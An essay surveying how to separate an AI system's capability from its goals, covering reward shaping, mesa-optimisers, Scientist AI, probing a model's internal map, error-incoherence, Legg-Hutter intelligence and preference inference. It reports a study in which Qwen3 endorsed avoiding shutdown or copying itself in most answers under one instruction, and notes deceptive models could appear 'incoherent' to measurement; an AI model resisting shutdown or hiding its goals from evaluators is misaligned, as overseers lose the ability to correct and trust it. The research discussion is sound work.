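Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concludes that reward is better understood as a tool for shaping a network than as a utility function, and that trained agents probably won't pursue reward for its own sake. He uses "reward optimiser" to mean an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the button press, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but that doesn't mean it will try to press it.

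Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red object around, then training favours heading for red objects exactly as much as it favours seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

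Turner gives a good argument against inferring what a trained machine pursues from its reward function, but the argument is a weaker guide to what the machine does pursue. The essay covers only methods that learn a policy without a world model, whereas a program that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward in a plain sense. Turner also says he hadn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and how machines obtain them, so further training could strengthen its reasoning about reward.

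Training might also produce a network that contains a planner. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Their glossary, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, reserves "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs. It also distinguishes three objectives. The training process optimises the base objective, the learned planner optimises the mesa-objective, and an observer would infer the behavioural objective from what the system does. Only a network with an internal search has a mesa-objective, so a network that has simply learned to turn left has a behavioural objective but no internal goal that could be replaced.

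Even a mesa-optimiser might fail the swap test in practice, because training forms its objective and its search together and doesn't label which is which. Whether large networks contain mesa-optimisers is an empirical question, and Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative. They add that a network without a mesa-optimiser might be safer, since it might not pursue its objective to harmful extremes.

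### Prediction without a goal

Bengio and colleagues propose building AI without a goal. They treat intelligence and goal-directedness as different properties, and call an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities is not goal-directed, but it becomes so if its trainers give one kind of answer double weight.

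A little arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose an event has probability p and the classifier reports q. A common training score is, on average,

p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

which is highest when q = p, so the classifier does best by reporting the true probability. If the trainers double the first term, the best report becomes 2p / (1 + p). An event with a probability of 0.5 then gets a report of about 0.67. The extra weight has no basis in the evidence, and it pulls the classifier's answers away from the facts.

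Bengio and colleagues class a language model trained only to predict human text as having no goals. Developers usually give such a model goals afterwards by training it further on instructions and human ratings. Bengio and colleagues instead want to build a two-part system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories about the causes of what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If someone asked how likely the robot is to reach the red room if it turns left, the system would give a probability of 0.9, whichever room that person preferred. It would not carry a goal over from one question to the next.

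They acknowledge that a user could turn this system into an agent by asking it how to achieve something, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. At the junction, a few lines of code could get the four probabilities from the system, multiply them by two utilities and send the better choice to the motors. The user could change the goal by editing the two utilities. This combined system passes the swap test about as well as the original robot.

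It is less clear whether the predictor has any capability by itself. The definition requires planning and acting as well as reasoning, and a predictor that only answers questions brings about very little. It would score close to zero before someone added the few lines of code and very highly afterwards, although its knowledge would be the same. We could instead say that it already maximises a utility function, the accuracy of its predictions. This would give it credit for predicting but not for planning, and a machine that can rate any plan we show it may still be bad at finding a good one among 10^15 candidates.

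It is probably most useful to assess the predictor together with a simple program that gives it a goal and carries out its answers. Giving the predictor alone a score of zero would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know what the machine makes possible. But the combined score depends on the program as well as the predictor, and a program that keeps notes or checks its work might get more out of the same predictor. Prediction can therefore be separated from motivation, at least in principle, but it is only part of what the definition means by capability.

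Scientist AI was still a proposal in 2025. Bengio and colleagues say that researchers had tried the methods for learning its theories only in narrow domains, with short theories, and had not yet shown that the methods would scale up. They also discuss how goals could emerge in the system despite its design.

### Looking for a map and a plan inside a language model

Most language-model agents in use have had further training and work in a loop of observations and actions, so they may well contain both knowledge and goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for both in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a written map of a square grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it to move one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and from completely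 open to mazes with a single route between any two points.

The researchers calculated the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and counted how often the model's moves followed one. 97.3% of its moves did on the smallest grids, and 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but only two thirds of its moves in mazes were correct. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than following a general preference, such as moving right.

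Another experiment added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, part of its motivation came from training and persisted when the prompt specified a different goal.

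Performance alone doesn't show why the model took a wrong turn, so the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity. The probes classified each square as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better of the two probe types was right for about 70% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

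Arghal and colleagues then judged the model's moves against this decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were best on this map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness, by which they mean how well its behaviour, beliefs and plans fit the goal of the task.

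That reading is plausible, but the figure probably overstates the evidence for it. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lie on a shortest route, so a map that puts the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right by luck. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and only 37.4% in the mazes, as one would expect if luck played a part. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the model seems to have used information that the probe missed. The researchers got a better fit by allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also gives any move more chances to count as correct.

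Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem in writing and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Its best result for getting all of the next five moves right was 7.3%, before reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The model seems to have held a rough map and plan at first, and then information more relevant to the next step.

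These results don't identify a separate goal inside the model. The probe treated "goal" as one more label for a square, like "wall", and a model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent its location. The experiment found information about where the goal square was, but not what made the model move towards it. It is also uncertain whether the model used the information the probes found. When the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere, its choices changed only if they made the replacement in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

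### Do errors follow one objective?

A machine with a good planner and the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for that pattern in several language models. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

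Their programming tasks use a set of tests to check the model's code. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Suppose one model always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, while another passes each of them half the time. Both pass 50% of tests on average, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. The measure describes the mistakes a model still makes, not how erratic it is in general. On a single test it equals p, so a model that passes nine times in ten counts as more incoherent than one that passes once in ten.

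The models were among the leading ones in summer 2025 and included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered.

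*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long chain can justify more. If so, answers reached through longer reasoning would vary more, whichever model produced them.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Learning the objective and learning to pursue it were therefore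 separable in this experiment, but it supplied a single, well-defined objective, which real training rarely does.

They infer from these results that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that developers train into a system. RobertM, a blogger, objects in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a model's inclinations. For example, suppose we tell the junction robot to reach the red room and it goes wrong.

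| | Same error every time | Different errors on different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | It ranks the blue room first | Its ranking changes from run to run |
| Poor knowledge or planning | Its map has the two rooms the wrong way round | Its camera is unreliable |

We can use error-incoherence to find which column a failure belongs in, but to separate motivation from capability we need to know the row. Variance also isn't always a failure. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, which would count as variance however well the machine played.

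The columns still provide some information. Another commenter argued that a machine with a powerful planner and a settled wrong goal belongs in the top left-hand corner, so errors that scatter more on hard tasks are weak evidence that a model isn't such a machine. Some of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word and that they had overstated the implications in places, but they defended the main finding. They also said that a model which deceived people to pursue its own goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. In a separate exchange, RobertM wrote that deceptive models seemed possible whether bias or variance fell faster, and that they would look friendly but "incoherent" when measured.

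## Scoring capability across many goals

A low score on one goal doesn't show whether a machine lacks skill or is pursuing something else. Testing it on many goals seems like a way to find out. A robot may happen to prefer the red room, but it can't prefer every outcome an examiner might name, so if it does well at most of them, the most likely explanation is skill. Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula.

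### The Legg-Hutter measure

They started from an informal definition, which they distilled from dozens of others: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To make it exact, they had to define an agent, an environment and a goal, and say how to combine the results from different environments.

In this framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent, π, is a policy that may depend on the whole history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history. The goal is whatever the environment rewards, so it has no separate symbol. "Reach the red room" and "reach the blue room" are therefore two different environments, even though the corridors are the same.

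The agent's success in one environment is V(π, μ), its expected total reward. Computing this total requires a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. Another averages 0.2 a step while exploring for 80 steps, then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step. With any such factor, however, rewards beyond a certain distance hardly count, and some tasks require looking further ahead than that. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines its own balance between early and late rewards.

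Their range of environments includes every one that meets this condition and whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an environment, K(μ), by the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, whereas a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, which gives the full measure:

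Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. If an agent earns nothing in a 10-bit environment where it could have earned 1, it would need to gain 1 in each of 1,024 environments of 20 bits to make up the loss.

The weights favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth, but choosing it would seem odd. Luck can make a sensible guess turn out badly, as with the decision to cross the street under the airliner, or make a foolish one succeed. But sensible guesses earn more reward on average over many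 environments, so luck has little effect on the total.

Legg and Hutter used the formula to compare some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very well in one fairly complex environment but fails in almost all others. It therefore scores below a basic program that records the rewards from each action and usually repeats the best one. That program scores below one that looks two steps ahead. For example, in a playground where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, none for climbing, and a larger one for sliding down, only the program that looks ahead learns that climbing is worthwhile.

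### AIXI, the top scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design by Hutter. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit what has happened so far. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan and takes the first step of the best one. This is the planning loop from the junction with no shortcuts, since the world model includes every computable hypothesis and the search covers every plan. No computer could run AIXI, and even K can't be computed for an arbitrary environment, so we can only approximate Υ.

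AIXI comes first, as expected, because Υ derives from an ordering of agents that Hutter had earlier constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Quarel and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about measures that average an agent's expected rewards over many environments with fixed weights. Under some technical conditions, an agent's score on such a measure equals its expected reward in one particular environment, apart from a constant factor. Legg and Hutter's measure meets these conditions, so AIXI's top score means that it earns the highest expected reward in one such environment.

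We can picture that environment as a lottery that picks one of the original environments, with probability proportional to its weight, and puts the agent there without revealing which one it is. The agent's expected reward in the lottery is its weighted average reward across the original environments. Skill at achieving goals in general is then skill at one enormous task with one reward. The definition still contains a utility function, which now combines those of the many goals, and the weights determine what it favours.

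### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the language we write it in, or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. A program for one machine can run on another if we add a translation program, so changing machines raises complexities by at most the translation program's length. But a translation program of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine as the right one.

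Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that choosing a machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language good at handling lists, gives more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly. A machine that resembles Prolog favours environments with logical rules. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, note that we could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess environments are the easiest to program. They suggest this flexibility might be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, is more critical and calls claims about AIXI's behaviour "highly subjective". He blames the theory for treating an agent's thinking as isolated from the environment in which it pursues its goals.

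Legg and Veness also built a working test. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic instructions, plus one they added for randomness, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often, so they didn't have to weight the environments separately. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, and tested most of the agents on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 turns per environment, the agents ranked as the researchers expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero and an approximation of AIXI scored highest, with three kinds of standard learning agent in between. With fewer turns the approximation lost its lead, apparently because its more complex world model took longer to learn. Giving it more time to search for plans consistently raised its score, but a longer memory for building its world model seemed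 to stop helping after a certain point.

Small changes to the language didn't alter the overall results, though Legg and Veness acknowledge that they used only one language. The choice matters most when agents have uneven abilities. If one agent beats another in every environment, it scores higher under any weights, but if each is better at different things, the ranking depends on the weights. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) predicts that AI will be uneven in this way, with superhuman performance in some areas and surprising mistakes in others. The paper keeps the idea that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, but argues that it "defies nonarbitrary reduction". On that view, a table of results would represent an agent's abilities more faithfully than a total.

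### Four robots at the junction

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the measure would still assume that the agent wants the reward. Legg and Hutter used a reward signal because they couldn't assume that an agent understands language. They compare this with testing an animal. We can't tell a rat what we want it to do, so we feed it when it does the right thing. They point out that this makes it hard to separate solving the task from working out what the task is. The method also works only if the rat is hungry enough to want the food.

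Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises this objection with the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait, however good she is at planning ahead. Chen also imagines comparing people with AI systems on a puzzle game, where the AI would probably aim only for a high score, while a person might sacrifice some points to enjoy the game more. His remedy is to assume that everyone who takes the test pursues the reward, though he thinks the resulting definition would leave out much of what we mean by intelligence.

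Four robots show what happens without that assumption. Each has to reach the red room in one test and the blue room in another. As before, the left-hand corridor leads to red with probability 0.9, and the right-hand one leads to blue with probability 0.8. The first, the competent robot, has an accurate world model and pursues whichever goal we assign. The second always goes left, and the third picks a corridor at random. The fourth, the contrary robot, has the same world model and search as the competent one but seeks the opposite of its assigned goal.

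| Robot | Score when the goal is red | Score when the goal is blue | Average | Average minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| Always left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contrary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.35 |

A robot that ignores its assigned goal always averages 0.5. Whatever it does, its chances of ending up in red and in blue add up to 1, so raising its chance of success at one goal lowers its chance at the other by the same amount. Averaging therefore fixes one problem with testing only on red, which would have made the robot that always goes left look excellent.

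The contrary robot knows as much as the competent robot and searches just as well, yet it scores lowest, far below a robot that picks corridors at random. If capability is skill in planning and reasoning, the contrary and competent robots should score the same. Legg and Hutter seem to have noticed this possibility, because they describe the random agent as the least intelligent, at least among agents "not actively trying to perform badly".

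The zero for the robot that always goes left also depends on giving the two goals equal weight. Suppose the reference machine makes the red goal much simpler to describe, so that red has a weight of 0.9 and blue 0.1. Always going left now scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, close to the competent robot's 0.89, while always going right scores only 0.26. Neither robot responds to its goal, but the one that goes left looks highly capable because left is the right direction for the goal with most of the weight.

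Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is slightly strange for rewards to come from the environment, as they do in their framework. In people, the pain of touching something hot arises inside the body. But if the agent controlled its own rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time. They say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but for convenience they made this system part of the environment. In either arrangement, capability and motivation are separate in the mathematics because Legg and Hutter wrote it that way, and the formula can't be used to tell whether a given machine will accept the goal it receives.

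### Negative intelligence

Alexander and Hutter proved that the result for the four robots holds in general. They allow rewards between −1 and 1, so environments can punish as well as reward. They define the dual of an agent as one that acts as the original would if every reward had the opposite sign. If the original seeks rewards and avoids punishments, its dual does the reverse with equal skill. The dual of an environment gives −r wherever the original gives r.

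The contrary robot is the dual of the competent one. Suppose the assigned room gives a reward of 0.5 and the other room −0.5, so that the two tests are duals of each other. The competent robot's expected reward is 0.4 when the goal is red and 0.3 when it is blue, so it averages 0.35, while the contrary robot averages −0.35.

The general proof takes only a few steps. Put the dual agent in the dual environment. Every reward it sees has the wrong sign, but it also reads every reward with the wrong sign, so it does just what the original agent would do in the original environment. The rewards it collects are therefore the same size with the opposite sign:

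V(dual of π, dual of μ) = −V(π, μ)

Now add up the results over all environments. If every environment has the same weight as its dual, the totals also differ only in sign:

Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way when we reverse them, so it is its own dual. Its score must equal its own negative, so it must be zero. An equal loss in the dual environment, where rewards are reversed, cancels any gain the agent makes by luck.

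This result holds only if the reference machine treats an environment and its dual as equally complex. Alexander and Hutter show how to turn any suitable machine into one that does. The new machine requires each program to begin with one of two keywords. One keyword reverses the sign of the rewards, so an environment and its dual have programs of the same length. The construction also needs a code in which no item is the ending of another, so that the machine can find where the description of a history begins. Legg and Veness had already used a single bit for the same purpose in their practical test, which is why their random agent scored zero. Alexander and Hutter note that without this symmetry, an environment that rewards every agent equally could be given enough weight to make all agents' scores positive.

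They also need environments in which the expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1, which is no longer guaranteed once punishments are allowed. If an environment alternates forever between a reward of 1 and a punishment of 1, the running total never converges, so no agent has a score there.

### Taking the absolute value

Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign, which gives the measure |Υ|. On a true-or-false test with 20 questions, someone who guesses will get about 10 right. Getting all 20 wrong is as hard as getting all 20 right, so we might assume that a person who scores 0 knew the answers and deliberately gave wrong ones. Similarly, |Υ| gives the competent and the contrary robot the same score, 0.35, which fits better with Bostrom's claim that intelligence can go with any goal. Alexander and Hutter regard both measures as valid, with Υ measuring performance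 and |Υ| measuring how consistently an agent drives the reward to an extreme in either direction.

If we knew that an agent's score was negative, we could put the agent to use by reversing the rewards. But Alexander and Hutter constructed a symmetric reference machine for which no procedure can always determine from an agent's description whether its score is positive or negative. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

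Taking the absolute value gives a positive score to agents that do the exact opposite of what we ask, but an agent with a goal of its own still scores zero. Suppose a robot's only goal is to reach its charging point, which is in the red room. It may plan brilliantly and solve mazes that would defeat the competent robot, but it ignores the reward, so it scores the same as a robot with no plans at all. An agent that understood the test and deliberately acted at random would also score zero.

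An agent can even apply its full skill to the rewards and still score zero. A robot might toss a coin before each test and then behave either as the competent robot or as the contrary one. At the junction it scores 0.55 and 0.45, the same as the robot that picks a corridor at random, although it plans perfectly every time. Alexander and colleagues show how to define such a mixture in Legg and Hutter's framework. They use it to prove that an averaged measure gives zero to every agent that is its own dual if and only if an agent and its dual always get opposite scores. This property is tidy for a measure of performance, but it also means that the scores from an agent's two skilled behaviours can cancel out.

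Taking the absolute value for each goal separately and then averaging doesn't help, because it would count a fixed habit as greater skill than responding to the goal. The robot that always goes left is 0.4 above the halfway mark on red and 0.4 below it on blue, so it would score 0.4, while the competent robot would score only 0.35.

Legg and Veness's test avoided these difficulties because every agent in it, apart from the random one, was designed to gain reward. It is less safe to assume that people are pursuing reward. In a related test by other researchers, people did no better than a simple learning program. Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns in the environments were too random for people. The people may also have cared too little about the score to do their best, and we can't rule that out from the scores alone.

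### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that starts from what the agent itself prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he asks how small a target the agent has hit. We rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, count those that rank at least as high as the one that came about, and divide by the total. The optimisation power in bits is

−log₂(number of outcomes at least as good / total number of outcomes)

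An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, because halving the set ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it. A score of 20 bits means the outcome is in about the top one-millionth.

Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes and the agent brings about the 1,024th best, for a score of 10 bits. If we reverse the ranking, nearly all the other outcomes are better than the one the agent achieved, and the score falls to about 0.001 bits. The score changes only because we have attributed a different goal to the agent. At the junction, where there are only two outcomes, reaching the preferred room scores 1 bit and reaching the other scores 0. If we rank the outcomes by the assigned goals, the competent robot averages 0.85 bits and the contrary robot 0.15, the same figures as in the table.

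The contrary robot also averages 0.85 bits when its own preferences are used to rank the outcomes. The robot that wants its charging point gets credit for its skill too. Yudkowsky's measure is therefore closer than Legg and Hutter's to what the definition was meant to capture, but to use the measure we must first know what the agent prefers. If we infer the preferences from the outcome, everything can get the highest possible score, as it did when we derived the utility function from the behaviour.

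We also need to compare the outcome with what might have happened otherwise. Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they seldom are. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Suppose a moving walkway takes anything left at the junction to the red room nine times in ten. A robot that wants red and gets there scores −log₂(0.9), or about 0.15 bits. If the walkway leads to blue nine times in ten, the same robot scores −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits, for reaching the red room. This seems right, since the robot had more to overcome in the second case, but the score now depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the robot.

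A single result can also reflect luck. An outcome drawn at random from a long list scores about 1.4 bits on average, and about one draw in 1,024 scores 10 bits or more. An observer would have to see the agent get high scores repeatedly before calling it skilled. The score also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of a million outcomes scores about 19 bits even if only the best is useful.

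### Can we leave out the agent's goal?

Some definitions of capability try to leave out the agent's preferences, for example by measuring only prediction. Prediction can be scored without a list of goals because, as *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* points out, there is only one way to score predictions, by checking them against reality, and only one reality to check them against. Two minds that predict extremely well will tend to agree, but two that are extremely good at steering the world may take it to different places.

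Scoring a system on its predictions still assumes that it reports what it expects. If something happens nine times in ten, a system that knows this will be right 90% of the time if it always says "yes", but only 10% of the time if it always says "no", which is much worse than tossing a coin. Alexander and Hutter remark that a system that deliberately mispredicts does worse than a blind guesser with no intelligence. Such a system is the counterpart of the contrary robot, even though there is no reward here.

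In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. He doesn't measure skill alone because designers can make a system good at almost any single task with enough practice or built-in knowledge. Suppose one program solves nine puzzles in ten after seeing a million examples, and another solves eight in ten after seeing twenty. The first program ranks higher on results, but the second ranks higher under Chollet's definition.

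Legg and Hutter had argued against including efficiency in the definition of intelligence, though they were thinking mainly of computing power. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Agents that learn from little data do score higher on their measure, since slow learners miss early rewards. Learning efficiency is useful for predicting how a system will cope with an unfamiliar task, but its present skill, however much practice it took, is more useful for judging what damage it could do tomorrow.

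Chollet's definition doesn't require the system to have a utility function, but acquiring a skill means improving, which requires a standard for what counts as better. In his formal version, each task has a scoring function, and the evaluator can decide how much each task matters. In a set of puzzles he designed, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how to turn a new grid into its partner. A system that finds the rule but then draws a different picture gets no credit, even though it has learned as much as one that answers correctly.

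We can also define capability by the test alone. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". He avoids the word "intelligence" because it may bring in assumptions from biology, and "intent" and "drives" because several incompatible explanations of what happens inside a system can fit the same outputs. We can use this definition without saying what the system wants, or whether it wants anything. If we change the instructions or the scoring, we are measuring a different capability.

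This is more modest than the other definitions and easier to apply, but the scoring rule still assigns numbers to outcomes, so it is a utility function that belongs to the examiner. We no longer claim that the machine has this function, yet its score depends on whether it acts as though it did. Hoscilowicz's own experiment shows how large this effect can be. He gave versions of Qwen3, an open language model, 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. To each he added one of two short instructions: to put finishing its task first and protect its ability to act, or to be open and obey human overrides. A second model then labelled the answers. For the larger of two models trained to follow instructions, 81.69% of answers proposed or endorsed the behaviour in question with the first instruction, and 2.82% did with the second.

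The model was the same in both conditions, and a few sentences of instruction would hardly have changed what it knew, but they changed how it used that knowledge. Hoscilowicz accounts for this with a second quantity, steerability, which is how effectively people can change a system's behaviour. He separates capability from something that plays part of the role of motivation, without mentioning desires. The rates are rough, since the model answered each scenario only once and an automatic judge applied the labels.

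If a system completes a task in a test, the test shows that it can do the task, but a failure is harder to interpret. With the second instruction, the same model refused in 19.72% of cases on grounds such as safety or policy. A test that gives points only for completed tasks would score each refusal as zero, the same score it would give a model that tried but couldn't do the task.

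## Telling skill from goals by watching behaviour

An examiner trying to tell whether a machine can't do a task or won't do it has to infer from its behaviour both what it was aiming at and how good it is at achieving that aim. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both. They were writing about people, because engineers hope to build AI systems that learn what we want by watching what we do, but their proofs apply equally to machines.

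### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment, which means the situations the agent can face, the actions open to it and the probabilities of what follows. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A policy π names one action for each situation. The planner p connects them, as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

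p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy if the planner p turns the reward function R into that policy. To learn the agent's skill and goal, an observer has to pick the right pair from all the compatible ones.

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function R fits any policy π, given a suitable planner. They proved it by defining a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, including R. They call the proof trivial. Such a planner ignores its goal, but nothing in the agent's behaviour rules it out.

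Suppose we have only ever seen the junction robot go left. For simplicity, assume it values one turn at 1 and the other at 0, and consider four planners.

| Planner | Action if left is worth 1 and right 0 | Action if left is worth 0 and right 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Left | Right |
| Minimiser | Right | Left |
| Always left | Left | Left |
| Always right | Right | Right |

Four of the eight combinations produce a left turn, two in each column. The robot may be a maximiser that values going left, a minimiser that values going right, or a device that goes left whatever it values. If all eight combinations were equally likely beforehand, the two goals are still equally likely after the left turn. We learn just as little about skill, because the maximiser, which always gets the highest possible reward, and the minimiser, which always gets the lowest, can both turn left.

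As we saw earlier, every policy maximises some utility function, so the robot could be the maximiser. If we don't assume that it maximises anything, it could also be the minimiser or the device. The difference matters in practice because the robots would respond differently to a new goal. If an engineer installs a reward of 1 for right and 0 for left, the maximiser will turn right. The minimiser already had that reward, so it will keep going left. The device will also keep going left.

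### Why watching for longer does not help

Several very different goals may explain an agent's behaviour in one environment. An observer who assumes the agent is perfectly rational can rule out the wrong ones by watching it in other environments. Only the zero point and scale of its rewards would then remain uncertain, and these don't affect its choices.

More observation doesn't help when the planner is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations it has never met. This observer can already predict every action, so watching the agent can't rule out any of the compatible pairs.

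The minimiser shows why. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we reverse the reward function as well, the two changes cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If a robot finds its way to the red room through a hundred different mazes, it could be maximising a utility function that assigns the room 1 or minimising one that assigns it −1. Testing the robot in more mazes won't show which it is doing.

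The same problem affects the contrary robot, which we described as an excellent planner that sought the opposite of its assigned goal. An observer without access to its design could equally well say that it accepted the assigned goal and planned as badly as possible.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity as Legg and Hutter did, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They show that we can't rely on this preference to tell skill from goals.

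Given any compatible pair, a short program can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. There are also three short recipes for turning a policy into a compatible pair:

- Use a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy, and make every reward 0.
- Use a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
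- Take the second pair and reverse the sign of both the planner and the rewards.

If the shortest description of the policy is 10,000 bits long and each of these steps takes 50 bits of code, any compatible pair can be at most about 100 bits shorter than each of the three. Yet the three contain no information about the agent beyond its behaviour.

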